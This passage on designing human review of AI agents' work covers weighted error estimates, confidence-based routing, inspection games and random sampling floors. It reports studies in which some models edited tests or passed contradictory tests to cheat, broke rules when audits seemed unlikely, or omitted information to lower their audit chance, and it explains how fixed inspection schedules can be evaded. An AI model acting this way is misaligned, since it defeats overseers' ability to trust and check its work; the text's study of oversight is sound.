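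This rule is for measuring errors. If the aim is to catch them, the thresholds based on escape cost still determine which groups to review in full. An insurer that already reads every disputed claim needs to sample only the routine ones.

### Correcting for unequal chances

Once some outputs are more likely to get a review than others, the share of reviewed outputs with defects no longer estimates the agent's error rate. Suppose 1% of the 4,000 summaries are defective, and the AI checker from the monitoring example flags half of the defective ones and 5% of the sound ones. The reviewer reads everything flagged and a random 10% of the rest, and misses nothing:

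| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 218 | 3,782 |
| Defective | 20 | 20 |
| Reviewed | 218 | 378 |
| Defects found, on average | 20 | 2 |
| Weight of each find | 1 | 10 |
| Estimated defects | 20 | 20 |

The reviewer finds 22 defects in 596 reviews, or 3.7%, which is far above the true rate of 1% for all summaries. Weighting each defect by the inverse of its summary's chance of being reviewed corrects the estimate. An unflagged summary had a one-in-ten chance of review, so a defect found in one counts as ten. The estimate is then 40 defects in 4,000 summaries, which matches the true rate.

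This works because an output with a selection chance of π counts as 1/π when the reviewer selects it and as zero otherwise, so it counts as one on average. The PCAOB's example of projecting errors is the simplest case. An auditor who checks every twentieth item and finds $3,000 of overstatements multiplies by 20 to estimate a total of $60,000.

The weighted estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one month. In about 12% of months, the reviewer would find no defects among the 378 unflagged summaries and estimate an error rate of 0.5%. Combining several months makes the estimate steadier.

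The weights also work only if the team knows every output's chance of selection and none of those chances is zero. FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British edition of the auditing standard, makes a known chance of selection part of statistical sampling. A reviewer who opens whatever looks interesting may find many defects, but nobody can tell how many similar ones are in the outputs they skipped.

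### An AI rating for everything

In two-stage review, an AI model rates every output and people review a random subset. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (May 2026) estimates the average human rating by taking the average AI rating and adding the average difference between the human and AI ratings in the subset. Each difference is weighted by the inverse of that output's chance of selection. A poor AI rater makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the team sets the selection chances itself.

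Suppose a study would need *n*₀ human reviews without AI. With *N* AI ratings, it needs about

*n* = *n*₀(1 − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²*n*₀/*N*),

where *R*² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings predict. For a study that would otherwise need 200 human reviews, the formula gives:

| *R*² | 400 AI ratings | 2,000 AI ratings | Unlimited AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
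| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

Better AI ratings clearly help more than extra ones. Even unlimited ratings can't reduce the number of human reviews below *n*₀(1 − *R*²).

In the paper, the share of human reviews can also differ between groups. In one example, the AI predicts human ratings well in one group of 500 (*R*² of 0.8) and poorly in another (0.3). The best division takes 94 human reviews, a bad one takes 195, and reviewing the same share of both groups takes about 101, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding a bad division. In the paper's other comparisons, the best division saves at most 12.9% over equal shares.

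Two-stage review saves the most work on an agent that makes many mistakes, because an *R*² of 0.7 is much harder to reach when defects are rare. At an error rate of 1%, the insurer's checker has an *R*² of only about 0.04, so its ratings would save at most 4% of the human reviews. A checker that caught 90% of defects and flagged 1% of sound summaries would have an *R*² of 0.42 at that error rate, and 0.83 if 20% of summaries were defective.

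The insurer can make better use of its weak checker by sampling flagged and unflagged summaries separately. Neyman allocation then assigns 19% of the reviews to the 5% of summaries that are flagged, and the insurer needs 28% fewer reviews than with a simple random sample.

### Does an agent's confidence show where the errors are?

An alternative to flags, used by many teams, is to ask the agent how confident it is and send the doubtful outputs to a person. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested this on six kinds of document work common in regulated financial firms, such as extracting fund terms and reconciling accounts. Four AI models did each task in three ways. Ahuja mainly measured how much of the output a person would have to inspect to keep the remaining errors below 1%. Ahuja set the confidence threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

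| What the model had to do | Share a person must inspect | Error limit held |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 100% | 20 of 20 setups |
| Also cite sources and state its confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Also check its own work | 44% | 16 of 20 |

Relying on stated confidence saved a lot of work, but in three of 20 setups it let through more errors than the limit allowed. Self-checking took nearly twice as long as citing and stating confidence alone, and saved little more work. For summaries of long documents, stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect statements barely better than chance.

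The 100% in the first row exaggerates the advantage of stated confidence. A random sample can also justify checking less than everything, though Ahuja reasons that only stated confidence can. Every model was right every time when extracting fields from fund documents, so a few hundred random checks would have justified releasing most of that work unread.

Agents also differ in how well they recognise their own mistakes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, had 16 AI systems audit 750 clinical cases. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence, and cases below a threshold went to a clinician. If a share *c* of cases is accepted without review, the overall reliability is

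*c* × (accuracy on accepted cases) + (1 − *c*) × (accuracy after human review).

Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated the two.

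Compared with random review, aiming reviews at risky cases cut the number needed by about two-fifths for Sonnet 5 and a fifth for GPT-5.4. Chatrath and colleagues set each system's threshold to reach 81% on half the cases, which left a margin, and then tested it on the rest. To reach 81% with random review, clinicians would have had to review just under half of either system's cases.

The exact difference between the two systems is less certain. The study assumed that human reviewers are right 90% of the time, but the doubtful cases may be harder than average. Some systems also used only a few confidence values, which limits the available thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and its confidence values ranked its answers better, but it needed nearly twice as much review because its nearest usable threshold was stricter than necessary. A target of 76% is low for medical work,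 and at 85% every system needed human review of more than 90% of cases.

A threshold can also look safe and then fail on new cases. With GLM-5.2, only 10.9% of cases went to review, and the estimated reliability was 76.2%. But the evidence was too weak to rule out a true figure as low as 72.5%, so the result didn't qualify. The researchers could judge this only because they had correct answers for the cases the system was confident about. A team whose experts see only the doubtful cases wouldn't have those answers.

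### Errors that nothing points to

Some errors leave no sign for a checker to find. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated reviews of US food benefits. A new law will make states pay part of these benefits themselves if their payment error rate is 6% or more. An AI system might notice that a caseworker mistyped the wage from a pay slip, but it can't find income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

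The simulation compared three ways of choosing what to review before payment, in the 27 jurisdictions at or above 6%:

| Method | Brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| Check specific problems that an AI system flags | 19 |
| Search the cases that a statistical model rates as riskiest | 25 |
| Check the flags first, then search the riskiest unflagged cases | 26 |

In Massachusetts, reviewers using only the flags ran out of errors to correct while the rate was still above 6%. Adding ordinary searches of unflagged cases brought the rate below 6%. In the places where both methods worked, using the risk model alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combined method.

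Nobody has tested such an AI system on real cases, so these results depend on assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors it could detect, and that checking a flag took 5 minutes while an ordinary search of one part of a case took 10 minutes. The number of successes for flags alone ranged from 14 to 27, depending on which errors the AI could detect, while the combined method varied less, from 25 to 27.

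Reviewers started the extra searches with the riskiest unflagged cases, but the simulation still depended on random review. Every month, states draw a random sample of households, and auditors examine each one closely, which includes interviewing the household again. Those audits provided the error rates and the data for training the risk model. Auditors also recorded the unreported income that no flag would have found.

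Aiming reviews at disagreements can also miss errors. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two ways of producing answers for 48 reports on electricity forecasts in Singapore. The two gave different answers for only five reports, and checking those five was enough to prove that they were equally accurate. That was the least checking needed to choose between them, but it didn't show that both were usually wrong. Checking all 48 showed that each was right on only eight.

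### What random review costs

A team that reviews only flagged or doubtful outputs can't tell whether the others are sound. In the insurer's example, reading only the flagged summaries would give an error rate of 0.5%, half the true rate. If the agent began making a new kind of mistake that the checker couldn't detect, the measured rate wouldn't change. Reviewing some outputs at random is the only dependable way to catch such mistakes, because it doesn't require anyone to know beforehand what they look like.

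It is easy to see why a busy team would drop it. The insurer's reviewer finds a defect in about every 11 flagged summaries, but only in every 189 unflagged ones. The unflagged summaries have an error rate of 0.53%, below the break-even rate of 1%. Each random review takes 6 minutes and prevents an expected 3.2 minutes of trouble, so its net cost is about 2.8 minutes:

| Random reviews of unflagged summaries per month | Review time | Net cost | Error rate at which the sample has a 95% chance of including a defect |
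|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 hours | 1.4 hours | 9.5% |
| 60 | 6 hours | 2.8 hours | 4.9% |
| 100 | 10 hours | 4.7 hours | 3.0% |
| 300 | 30 hours | 14 hours | 1.0% |

A hundred random reviews seem a reasonable choice for the insurer. If a new fault raised the error rate among unflagged summaries to 3%, about 113 defects a month would escape without random review, a loss of more than 1,100 hours. The sample would very probably include at least one of these defects, at a net loss of less than five hours a month. Finding one would be a good reason to read more unflagged summaries and look for the same fault, but it wouldn't prove that the rate had risen, since even at the usual 0.53% a sample of 100 contains a defect about two months in five.

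## What if the work changes when it is being inspected?

The earlier models assume that whether an output is defective doesn't depend on whether anyone will review it. This is true of a machine that stamps bolts, but it may not be true of a person who can save time by doing the work badly. Inspection games, a branch of game theory, cover the second case. An inspector can check only part of what another party does, and that party considers the chance of a check when deciding whether to break a rule.

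The subject began with arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as factory products limited by a treaty or tremors that could be secret nuclear tests. The other side may tamper with what the inspector samples from. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes later applications of the theory to auditing, insurance and pollution control.

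*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspection games from quality control, where nobody acts strategically. Lieberman's worst case for continuous sampling also assumes that defects arrive at the worst possible moments, but nobody gains from them, so no penalty could prevent them.

### A contractor who might cut corners

Suppose the insurer pays an outside contractor to write claim summaries. The contractor can save 20 minutes by not reading the claim file, but the summary will then be defective. If the insurer finds out, the contractor loses the equivalent of 180 minutes in unpaid work and lost fees. A review takes 6 minutes and always exposes the violation, and an escape loses the insurer 600 minutes. The results for each side, in minutes, are:

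| | Contractor reads the file | Contractor skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer reviews | Insurer −6, contractor 0 | Insurer −6, contractor −180 |
| Insurer doesn't review | Insurer 0, contractor 0 | Insurer −600, contractor +20 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the insurer always reviews, the contractor reads every file, and the reviews are wasted. If the insurer then stops, the contractor starts skipping files, which makes review worthwhile again. In the only stable outcome, called a Nash equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with probabilities that give neither a reason to change.

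Let *g* be the contractor's gain from an undetected violation and *b* the loss from a detected one. If the insurer reviews with probability *x*, skipping a file gains the contractor (1 − *x*)*g* − *xb* on average. This is zero when

*x* = *g*/(*g* + *b*),

which is 20/200, or 10%. At a lower review rate the contractor would skip every file, and at a higher one none.

The insurer is indifferent when a review costs as much as it saves. If violations occur with probability *y*, that means *k* = *yL*, so

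*y* = *k*/*L*,

or 1%. This is the break-even error rate of the all-or-none rule. In that rule the error rate is given and the insurer responds to it. Here the contractor also responds to the insurer, and this pushes the violation rate to the one level at which the insurer has no reason to review either more or less.

### Why a higher penalty doesn't reduce violations

Each side's rate depends only on the other side's gains and losses:

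| Change | Review rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| The contractor loses 380 minutes if found out | 5% | 1% |
| Skipping a file saves 60 minutes | 25% | 1% |
| A review takes 3 minutes | 10% | 0.5% |
| An escape loses 1,200 minutes | 10% | 0.5% |

A heavier penalty makes the contractor more cautious at first. The insurer then finds fewer violations and reviews less, until skipping files is as attractive to the contractor as before. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) uses this reasoning to explain why many field studies haven't found less crime where punishments are harsher. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) calls it the "strategic incentive effect".

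The prediction depends on both sides adjusting fully. A real contractor may fear a large penalty without realizing that the insurer will respond by reviewing less.

The insurer also does poorly at the equilibrium. Reviewing 10% of summaries takes an average of 0.6 minutes per summary, and escapes lose another 5.4 minutes, so the total is 6 minutes, the same as reviewing everything.

The insurer does much better if it can commit to a review rate in advance. Suppose it announces that it will review a random 11% of summaries, and the contractor believes it. Skipping a file would now lose the contractor 2 minutes on average, so the contractor reads them all. The insurer spends 0.66 minutes per summary and has no escapes. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. It works only if the insurer keeps reviewing when it finds nothing, even though each individual review then looks like a waste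 of 6 minutes.

If reviewers miss violations, the insurer needs to review more summaries. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) shows that the inspected party obeys the rules if the chance of detection is high enough compared with the gain from breaking them and the penalty for being caught. In the example, that chance must be above 10%, so a reviewer who finds 60% of violations would have to read about 17% of summaries. If the contractor stood to gain 300 minutes and lose only 180, the chance would have to be above 62.5%, which this reviewer could not reach even by reading every summary.

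The review rate needed for deterrence can also differ between kinds of work. If skipping the file saves 60 minutes on a disputed claim and 20 on a routine one, the insurer must review more than 25% of the disputed claims and more than 10% of the routine ones. The escape cost *L* affects whether deterrence is worthwhile, but not these thresholds.

### One inspection in two days

Dresher's game shows how to time inspections when there are fewer inspections than periods in which a violation could happen. The smallest case has two days and one inspection. The inspected party can commit one violation. It gains 1 if the violation succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector is there. It sees whether the inspector has come, so if the inspector comes on the first day, it can commit the violation on the second without risk. If the inspector doesn't come on the first day, he is certain to come on the second,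 and the inspected party obeys the rules that day.

| When the inspector comes | Average gain from violating on day 1 | Average gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Always day 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Always day 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Day 1 or day 2, by a coin toss | 0 | 1/2 |
| Day 1 with probability 1/3, otherwise day 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Either fixed schedule lets the inspected party gain the full 1. Choosing the day by coin toss reduces that gain to 1/2, and the best plan, in the last row, reduces it to 1/3. The best plan favours the second day because an inspection on the first day leaves the second unprotected.

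von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves the game for any number of days, inspections and intended violations. The inspector's best probabilities don't depend on how many violations the other side intends. This is useful in practice, because an inspector rarely knows what happened on the days without an inspection.

*Recursive Inspection Games* also shows that when only one inspection is available, the best plan is to make it equally likely on every day except the last, and more likely on the last. Suppose the insurer may visit the contractor once in a five-day week, and the contractor loses nine times as much from a discovered violation as it gains from a successful one, as in the earlier example. The insurer should visit on each of the first four days with probability 1/14 and on Friday with probability 10/14. The contractor can still expect to gain 4/14, or 29%, of what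 it would gain from a successful violation.

Most of that weakness comes from the fixed quota, because the contractor knows nobody will come again after the first visit. If the insurer instead decided at random each morning whether to visit, with an 11% chance of going, the contractor would lose a little on average by committing a violation on any day. The insurer would average only 0.55 visits a week, but it would need some flexibility because about one week in ten would have two or more. A treaty or contract could therefore specify the average number of inspections instead of the exact number, which von Stengel suggests as an extension of the model.

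The same applies to choosing among finished summaries. If the insurer reads every tenth one in order and the contractor works this out, the contractor can skip reading the file for the other nine without being caught. For every ten summaries, the contractor then saves 180 minutes and the insurer loses 5,400. Reviewing a random 11% instead takes almost the same time, and the contractor can then expect to lose more than it gains from any violation.

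Ticket inspections in Munich show what happens when inspections aren't random enough. In Avenhaus's model, the share of passengers who travel without a ticket should settle at the level where fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of that cost. Avenhaus says one reason was that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. Another was that the inspectors took too little account of when and how often different passengers travelled.

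### Honest errors

Review can't deter a mistake that its maker doesn't notice, so it reduces honest errors only by finding them. Suppose the contractor in the example also makes honest errors in 2% of summaries. Reviewing a random 11% of summaries stops all the deliberate violations, but 89% of the honest errors still reach the insurer's staff. The earlier models therefore still apply to honest errors, and under them, the best policy at a 2% error rate is to review everything.

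When honest errors are rarer, they replace some of the deliberate violations. If 0.6% of summaries contain an honest error and the insurer can't commit to a review rate, deliberate violations settle at about 0.4%, because the insurer responds to the total of 1%. Avenhaus reports a similar result, that including passengers who own a monthly ticket but forget to carry it doesn't change the model's conclusions much.

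An agent that misreads a date format has made an honest error. Threatening it with more reviews will achieve nothing, but a clearer instruction or an automatic date check may well help.

### What carries over to AI agents

Random selection is easy to apply to AI agents. It helps whenever the quality of the work might depend on whether a review is likely, and AI models do sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. A team can pick outputs for review at random, preferably after the agent has finished them, without having to believe that the agent has intentions. Random selection takes no more review time than a fixed schedule.

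Avenhaus argues that nobody can show that inspections make compliance a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain by cheating. This is a reply to arms control officials, who have often objected that inspection models assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. The same reply applies to a team that feels it has no reason to suspect its agent.

Deterrence also requires the agent to respond to consequences. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested a simple version of deterrence with five models and 20 coding tasks. In each task, one of the supplied tests contradicted the written specification, so no correct program could pass them all. In half of the 600 attempts, the instructions said that a human auditor would review every file change. An attempt counted as cheating if the agent edited the tests or made its program pass the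 contradictory test.

Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of attempts. Ozer and Nti had preregistered the prediction that the auditor warning would reduce cheating, but the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The warning may still have had a small effect, particularly since two of the models had no cheating to reduce. It also mentioned no penalty, so in the terms of the game it raised the chance of inspection without specifying *b*.

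Telling the models that the specification took priority over the tests worked much better, and none of the seven cheated in 280 attempts. This suggests that much of the cheating came from unclear priorities, even though the three models that cheated had identified the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of attempts. Clearer instructions could have prevented that cheating without any review.

Some models respond to stated penalties, though not always in the intended direction. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier under a rule that required environmental certification. The cheapest certified supplier charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the rule every time when it was stated as a requirement with no mention of a fine. It obeyed only 34% of the time when the instructions added that an audit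 was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, but 100% of the time when they described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed every time with or without the $2,400 fine.

Gemini's choices fit the inspection game quite well, since an unlikely fine of $2,400 is a smaller expected loss than a certain extra charge of $2,400. But the company would pay the fine, not the model. The experiment therefore shows that some models take their user's costs into account, not that they respond to penalties of their own. Each percentage also comes from at most 25 trials, and most of the models were open-weight models that companies might adapt for their own use. A team that uses such a model would be safer stating the rule firmly and leaving out small penalties.

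Models also seem to respond less when they have to work out the consequences themselves. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose between truthful and misleading reports under different audit rules. When the instructions listed the expected reward for each report, the models overwhelmingly chose the one with the highest reward. When the instructions only described the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often, even where it had the highest reward. Experiencing punishment may not help either. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players contributed to a shared fund. The option to punish others raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered those of AI agents at every model size tested.

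The study of audit rules also supports keeping some reviews random. In its calculations, when the report affected the chance of an audit, an ideal reward-seeker did best by leaving out information in about 40% of cases. When the chance didn't depend on the report, the truthful report was always best. A minimum audit rate of 10% that didn't depend on the report was enough to make the truthful report best in 98% of cases. An agent's stated confidence, which many teams use to decide what to review, is also a report that affects its own chance of review.

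Training can apply consequences to a model more directly. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write code and another to audit it, with rewards that depended on what both did. By "incentive" they mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, so the model doesn't have to reason about rewards. Their equilibrium has the same structure as the insurer's, and a heavier penalty for the coding model likewise reduces auditing. Because that equilibrium is generally unstable, they kept adjusting the rewards during training, which reduced made-up answers on programming tests by up to 52%.

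A team that only buys access to a finished model can still write penalties into its contract with the vendor. The vendor has money to lose and can decide how carefully to test the next version.

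## Why keep reviewing an agent that rarely errs?

If an agent's error rate falls from 5% to 0.05%, it makes one mistake where it used to make a hundred. How much review this saves depends on the model. In the running example, where a review takes 6 minutes and an escape loses 600, the answers are:

| Error rate | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share to review under the all-or-none rule | 100% | 0% | 0% |
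| Best review time in the search model | 8.9 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| The same, if an escape loses 60,000 minutes | 32 minutes | 20.5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Share reviewed under CSP-1 (50 clean reviews, then one in ten) | 59% | 12% | 10% |
| Steps between checkpoints, if the rate is per step | 9 | 28 | 89 |
| Clean reviews needed to show a rate below 1% | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| Chance that the agent passes that test | Almost 0 | 22% | 86% |

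Under the all-or-none rule, review drops from full to none when the error rate falls to 1%, and stays at none as the agent improves further. The same is true of the search model below its own threshold. When the stakes are high enough that review remains worthwhile throughout, the length of the review falls only with the logarithm of the error rate. The square-root rule puts checkpoints ten times as far apart, so a 400-step job needs four or five checks instead of about 45.

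A better agent needs as many clean reviews as a worse one, because the number depends only on the error rate the owner will tolerate. The better agent is only more likely to pass. Lijo concludes from a similar calculation that an agent earns autonomy by having its work checked, not through benchmark scores.

### What a review is worth as information

A review removes defects and also helps to show whether the agent is still as good as it was. The all-or-none rule counts only the first benefit. *A Bayes Approach to a Quality Control Model* (Girshick and Rubin, 1952) builds a theory of inspection around the second. It models a production process that moves with known probabilities between four states, two of which are states of repair.

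Taylor (1965), in *Statistical Control of a Bernoulli Process*, works out the case where each item simply passes or fails. The machine starts in a good state, with a share *g* of its items defective. On average, once in every *M* items it switches to a bad state, with a larger share *b* defective, and stays there until someone repairs it. The operator can't see the state but can calculate the probability *x* that it is bad. After a defect, Bayes' rule changes *x* to

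*xb* / [*xb* + (1 − *x*)*g*].

After a sound item, the same formula applies with 1 − *b* and 1 − *g* in place of *b* and *g*. The chance that the machine switches before the next item then adds (1 − *x*)/*M* to the new value. The operator repairs the machine when *x* passes a critical value.

In Taylor's example, the machine goes bad about once in 50 items, and its defect rate then jumps from 1% to 20%. Each defect costs 0.6 times as much as a repair. The best policy is to repair when *x* reaches about 70%, which gives an average cost per item of 4.2% of the cost of a repair. An operator who ignored the items and repaired on the best fixed schedule would pay about 6.7%, and one who always knew the machine's state would pay 2.6%. Nobody removes defective items in this example, so the saving of 2.5 percentage points over the fixed schedule comes entirely from information about the machine's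 state. That information is imperfect, so about a quarter of the repairs are to a machine that is still good.

In Taylor's model, the operator inspects every item for free. *Quality Control Under Markovian Deterioration* (Ross, 1968) adds a charge for each inspection and lets the operator skip inspections. Ross proves that inspecting is never worthwhile just after the operator has found the machine in its good state. Each uninspected item then raises *x*, so an inspection may become worthwhile later.

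Ross also shows that the best policy sometimes needs four zones as *x* rises, not just the three that Girshick and Rubin had stated. In one of Ross's examples, the operator should inspect when *x* is between 40% and 49%, leave the machine alone between 49% and 52%, and repair it above that. In the narrow zone just below 52%, repair becomes the right choice after one more item, so inspecting first would be of little use.

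### The lowest sampling fraction worth keeping

Suppose the insurer's agent normally gets 0.1% of summaries wrong. About once in every 20,000 summaries, or 100 working days, something changes and its error rate jumps to 5% until someone fixes it. A review prevents an expected loss of 0.6 minutes in normal times and 30 minutes after the change. It takes 6 minutes, so it pays for itself only when the probability of a change is above

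(0.01 − 0.001)/(0.05 − 0.001) = 18%.

If nobody reads any summaries and no other information arrives, that probability reaches 18% after about 4,000 summaries, or 20 working days. The all-or-none rule would then require full review, even though the agent's normal error rate is only a tenth of the break-even rate.

Reading a small sample keeps this uncertainty from building up. A sound summary slightly lowers the probability that the agent has changed, while a defect multiplies the odds by 50. If the insurer had put that probability at 1%, one defect would raise it to 34%, enough to justify full review.

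To find the best sampling fraction *f*, suppose that the reviewer reads all of the next 60 summaries after finding any defect in the sample. If the error rate has risen to 5%, there is a 95% chance that those 60 contain another defect, in which case full review continues until someone fixes the agent. Let *h* be the share of escapes that customers complain about quickly enough to start the same follow-up, and suppose it is 2%.

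After a change, each defect alerts the team with probability *f* + (1 − *f*)*h*. The average number of escapes before the team notices is therefore

(1 − *f*) / [*f* + (1 − *f*)*h*].

In normal times, each sampled review has a net cost *c* of about 5.7 minutes. That is 6 minutes for the review, less the 0.6 it saves, plus 0.3 for follow-ups after isolated defects. Over *M* outputs, the total is

*Mfc* + *L*(1 − *f*) / [*f* + (1 − *f*)*h*],

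and it is lowest when

*f* + (1 − *f*)*h* = √(*L*/(*Mc*)).

For the insurer, the right-hand side is 7.2%. Complaints provide part of that, and the best sampling fraction is 5.3%, or about 11 summaries a day. The totals per 20,000 summaries are:

| Sampling fraction | Net hours of review | Escapes after a change | Hours lost to them | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
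| 1% | 19 | 33 | 332 | 351 |
| 2% | 38 | 25 | 247 | 286 |
| 5.3% | 102 | 13 | 131 | 233 |
| 10% | 191 | 8 | 76 | 267 |
| 20% | 382 | 4 | 37 | 419 |

Almost every one of these reviews takes more time than it saves, but together they cut the total time by more than half compared with reviewing nothing.

This minimum depends mainly on how often the agent changes and hardly at all on its normal error rate. If the normal error rate fell another tenfold, to 0.01%, the best fraction to review would go from 5.3% to 5.2%. The bad error rate doesn't appear in the formula, because a worse agent produces defects faster but the reviewer also finds one sooner. The minimum is lower than the 15% that suited the agent with a normal error rate of 1%, mainly because one defect is much stronger evidence of a change when defects are rare.

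In normal times, the reviewer would find a defect about once every 93 working days, and people tend to miss more defects when they are rare. But even if this reviewer caught only 70% of defects, the best fraction of work to review would rise only to 5.8%.

A minimum review rate of this size has a precedent. Girshick (1954), in *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control*, designed a plan for the US Census Bureau's card-punch operators, whose average error rate almost never exceeded 2%. Inspectors read one card in 20, or one in 50 after good results. Girshick accepted that inspecting good work is in a sense wasteful, but warned that too small a sample may not reveal a change in quality quickly.

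### How often does an agent get worse?

The insurer has to estimate *M* from its own records. Ross gives a formula for a process that someone has checked at regular intervals. If each interval lasts *n* days and the process is still good at a share *q* of the checks, the estimated chance of a change per day is

1 − *q*^(1/*n*).

Suppose the team checks the agent thoroughly every 20 working days and finds it unchanged nine times out of ten. The estimated chance of a change is then 0.53% a day, or one change in 190 working days. If all ten checks had found no change, the estimate would be zero, which is far too optimistic because, by the zero-failure rule, 200 working days without a change are still compatible with one change every 67 days.

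*Estimation of Process Parameters to Determine the Optimum Diagnosis Interval* (2008) warns that a factory with poor estimates of this kind can choose the wrong interval and lose a lot of money. It proposes combining the records with engineers' knowledge of the process and tests this in a case study of a hot rolling mill. For an agent, that knowledge would include the vendor's release schedule and any planned changes to tools or documents.

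Because of the square root, misjudging how often changes occur does less damage. If the insurer believed changes were a quarter as common as they are, it would read only 1.7% of summaries, and its total would be about 30% above the minimum.

### Longer tasks and higher stakes

An agent that improves may also be given harder work. The usual measure of this is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

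An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on about half of tasks that long. If its risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task, its error rate is below 1% only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. The limit may be even shorter for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths at 80% success and reports that estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal measurements and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks. The error rate on such work is far above any plausible break-even point, so reviewing all of it is clearly better than reviewing none.

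The growth rate of agents' time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cotra estimates that horizons doubled a little under twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, they grow tenfold in about two years.

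If a team doubles the length of its tasks whenever the agent's horizon doubles, the error rate per output doesn't fall. People already delegate fairly long tasks. According to OpenAI, in May 2026 more than 70% of users of its coding agent Codex gave it at least one task that would take a person over an hour.

Longer tasks also tend to raise the escape cost, because more work depends on the result. Under the all-or-none rule, the case for review depends on the ratio *pL/k*. To keep that ratio the same after a hundredfold fall in the error rate per step, one of these changes would be enough:

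| What changes | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Escape cost alone | 100 times as high |
| Review cost alone | From 6 minutes to 3.6 seconds |
| Task length, if the escape cost grows in proportion and review time stays the same | 10 times as long |
| Task length, if the escape cost and review time both grow in proportion | 100 times as long |

In the third row, a task ten times as long has about ten times the chance of an error and also loses ten times as much when it fails. The fourth row is more realistic if the reviewer has to read everything. A team can stay closer to the third row by asking for work that is quick to verify, such as calculations with an automatic test.

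The sampling floor depends on the escape cost less strongly. Ignoring complaints, *L* has to rise fourfold to double it.

### More output and cheaper checking

More output doesn't cancel an improvement in quality in the same way. If an agent's error rate falls to a hundredth of what it was but it writes a hundred times as many summaries, the same number of errors escape review each day. But each review prevents only a hundredth of the loss it used to, so the extra output doesn't change the result of the all-or-none rule.

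The best sampling fraction falls as volume grows, provided that changes don't become more frequent in calendar time. If the insurer's agent wrote 800 summaries a day instead of 200, the best fraction would fall from 5.3% to 1.7%, and the reviewer would read about 13 a day instead of 11. At more than about 2,600 summaries a day, complaints alone would reveal a change soon enough.

The volume of an agent's work matters more when all of it still needs review. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to a company figure quoted in Fortune (2026). In the GDPval tasks, review took 27% as long as doing the work by hand. If each agent-workday produced a human day's worth of work and needed the same share of review, checking all of it would take 84% of the staff's working time.

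An AI reviewer could take over much of this checking. Suppose one finds 60% of the insurer's defects, wrongly flags 2% of sound summaries, and costs as much per summary as three seconds of a person's time. A person spends 6 minutes on each false flag, which adds an average of 0.12 minutes per summary. Checking every summary is then worthwhile if the error rate is above about 0.05%, compared with 1% for a perfect human reviewer. Even a free AI reviewer would not be worthwhile below about 0.03%, because people would still have to handle its false flags.

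### When is it right to stop?

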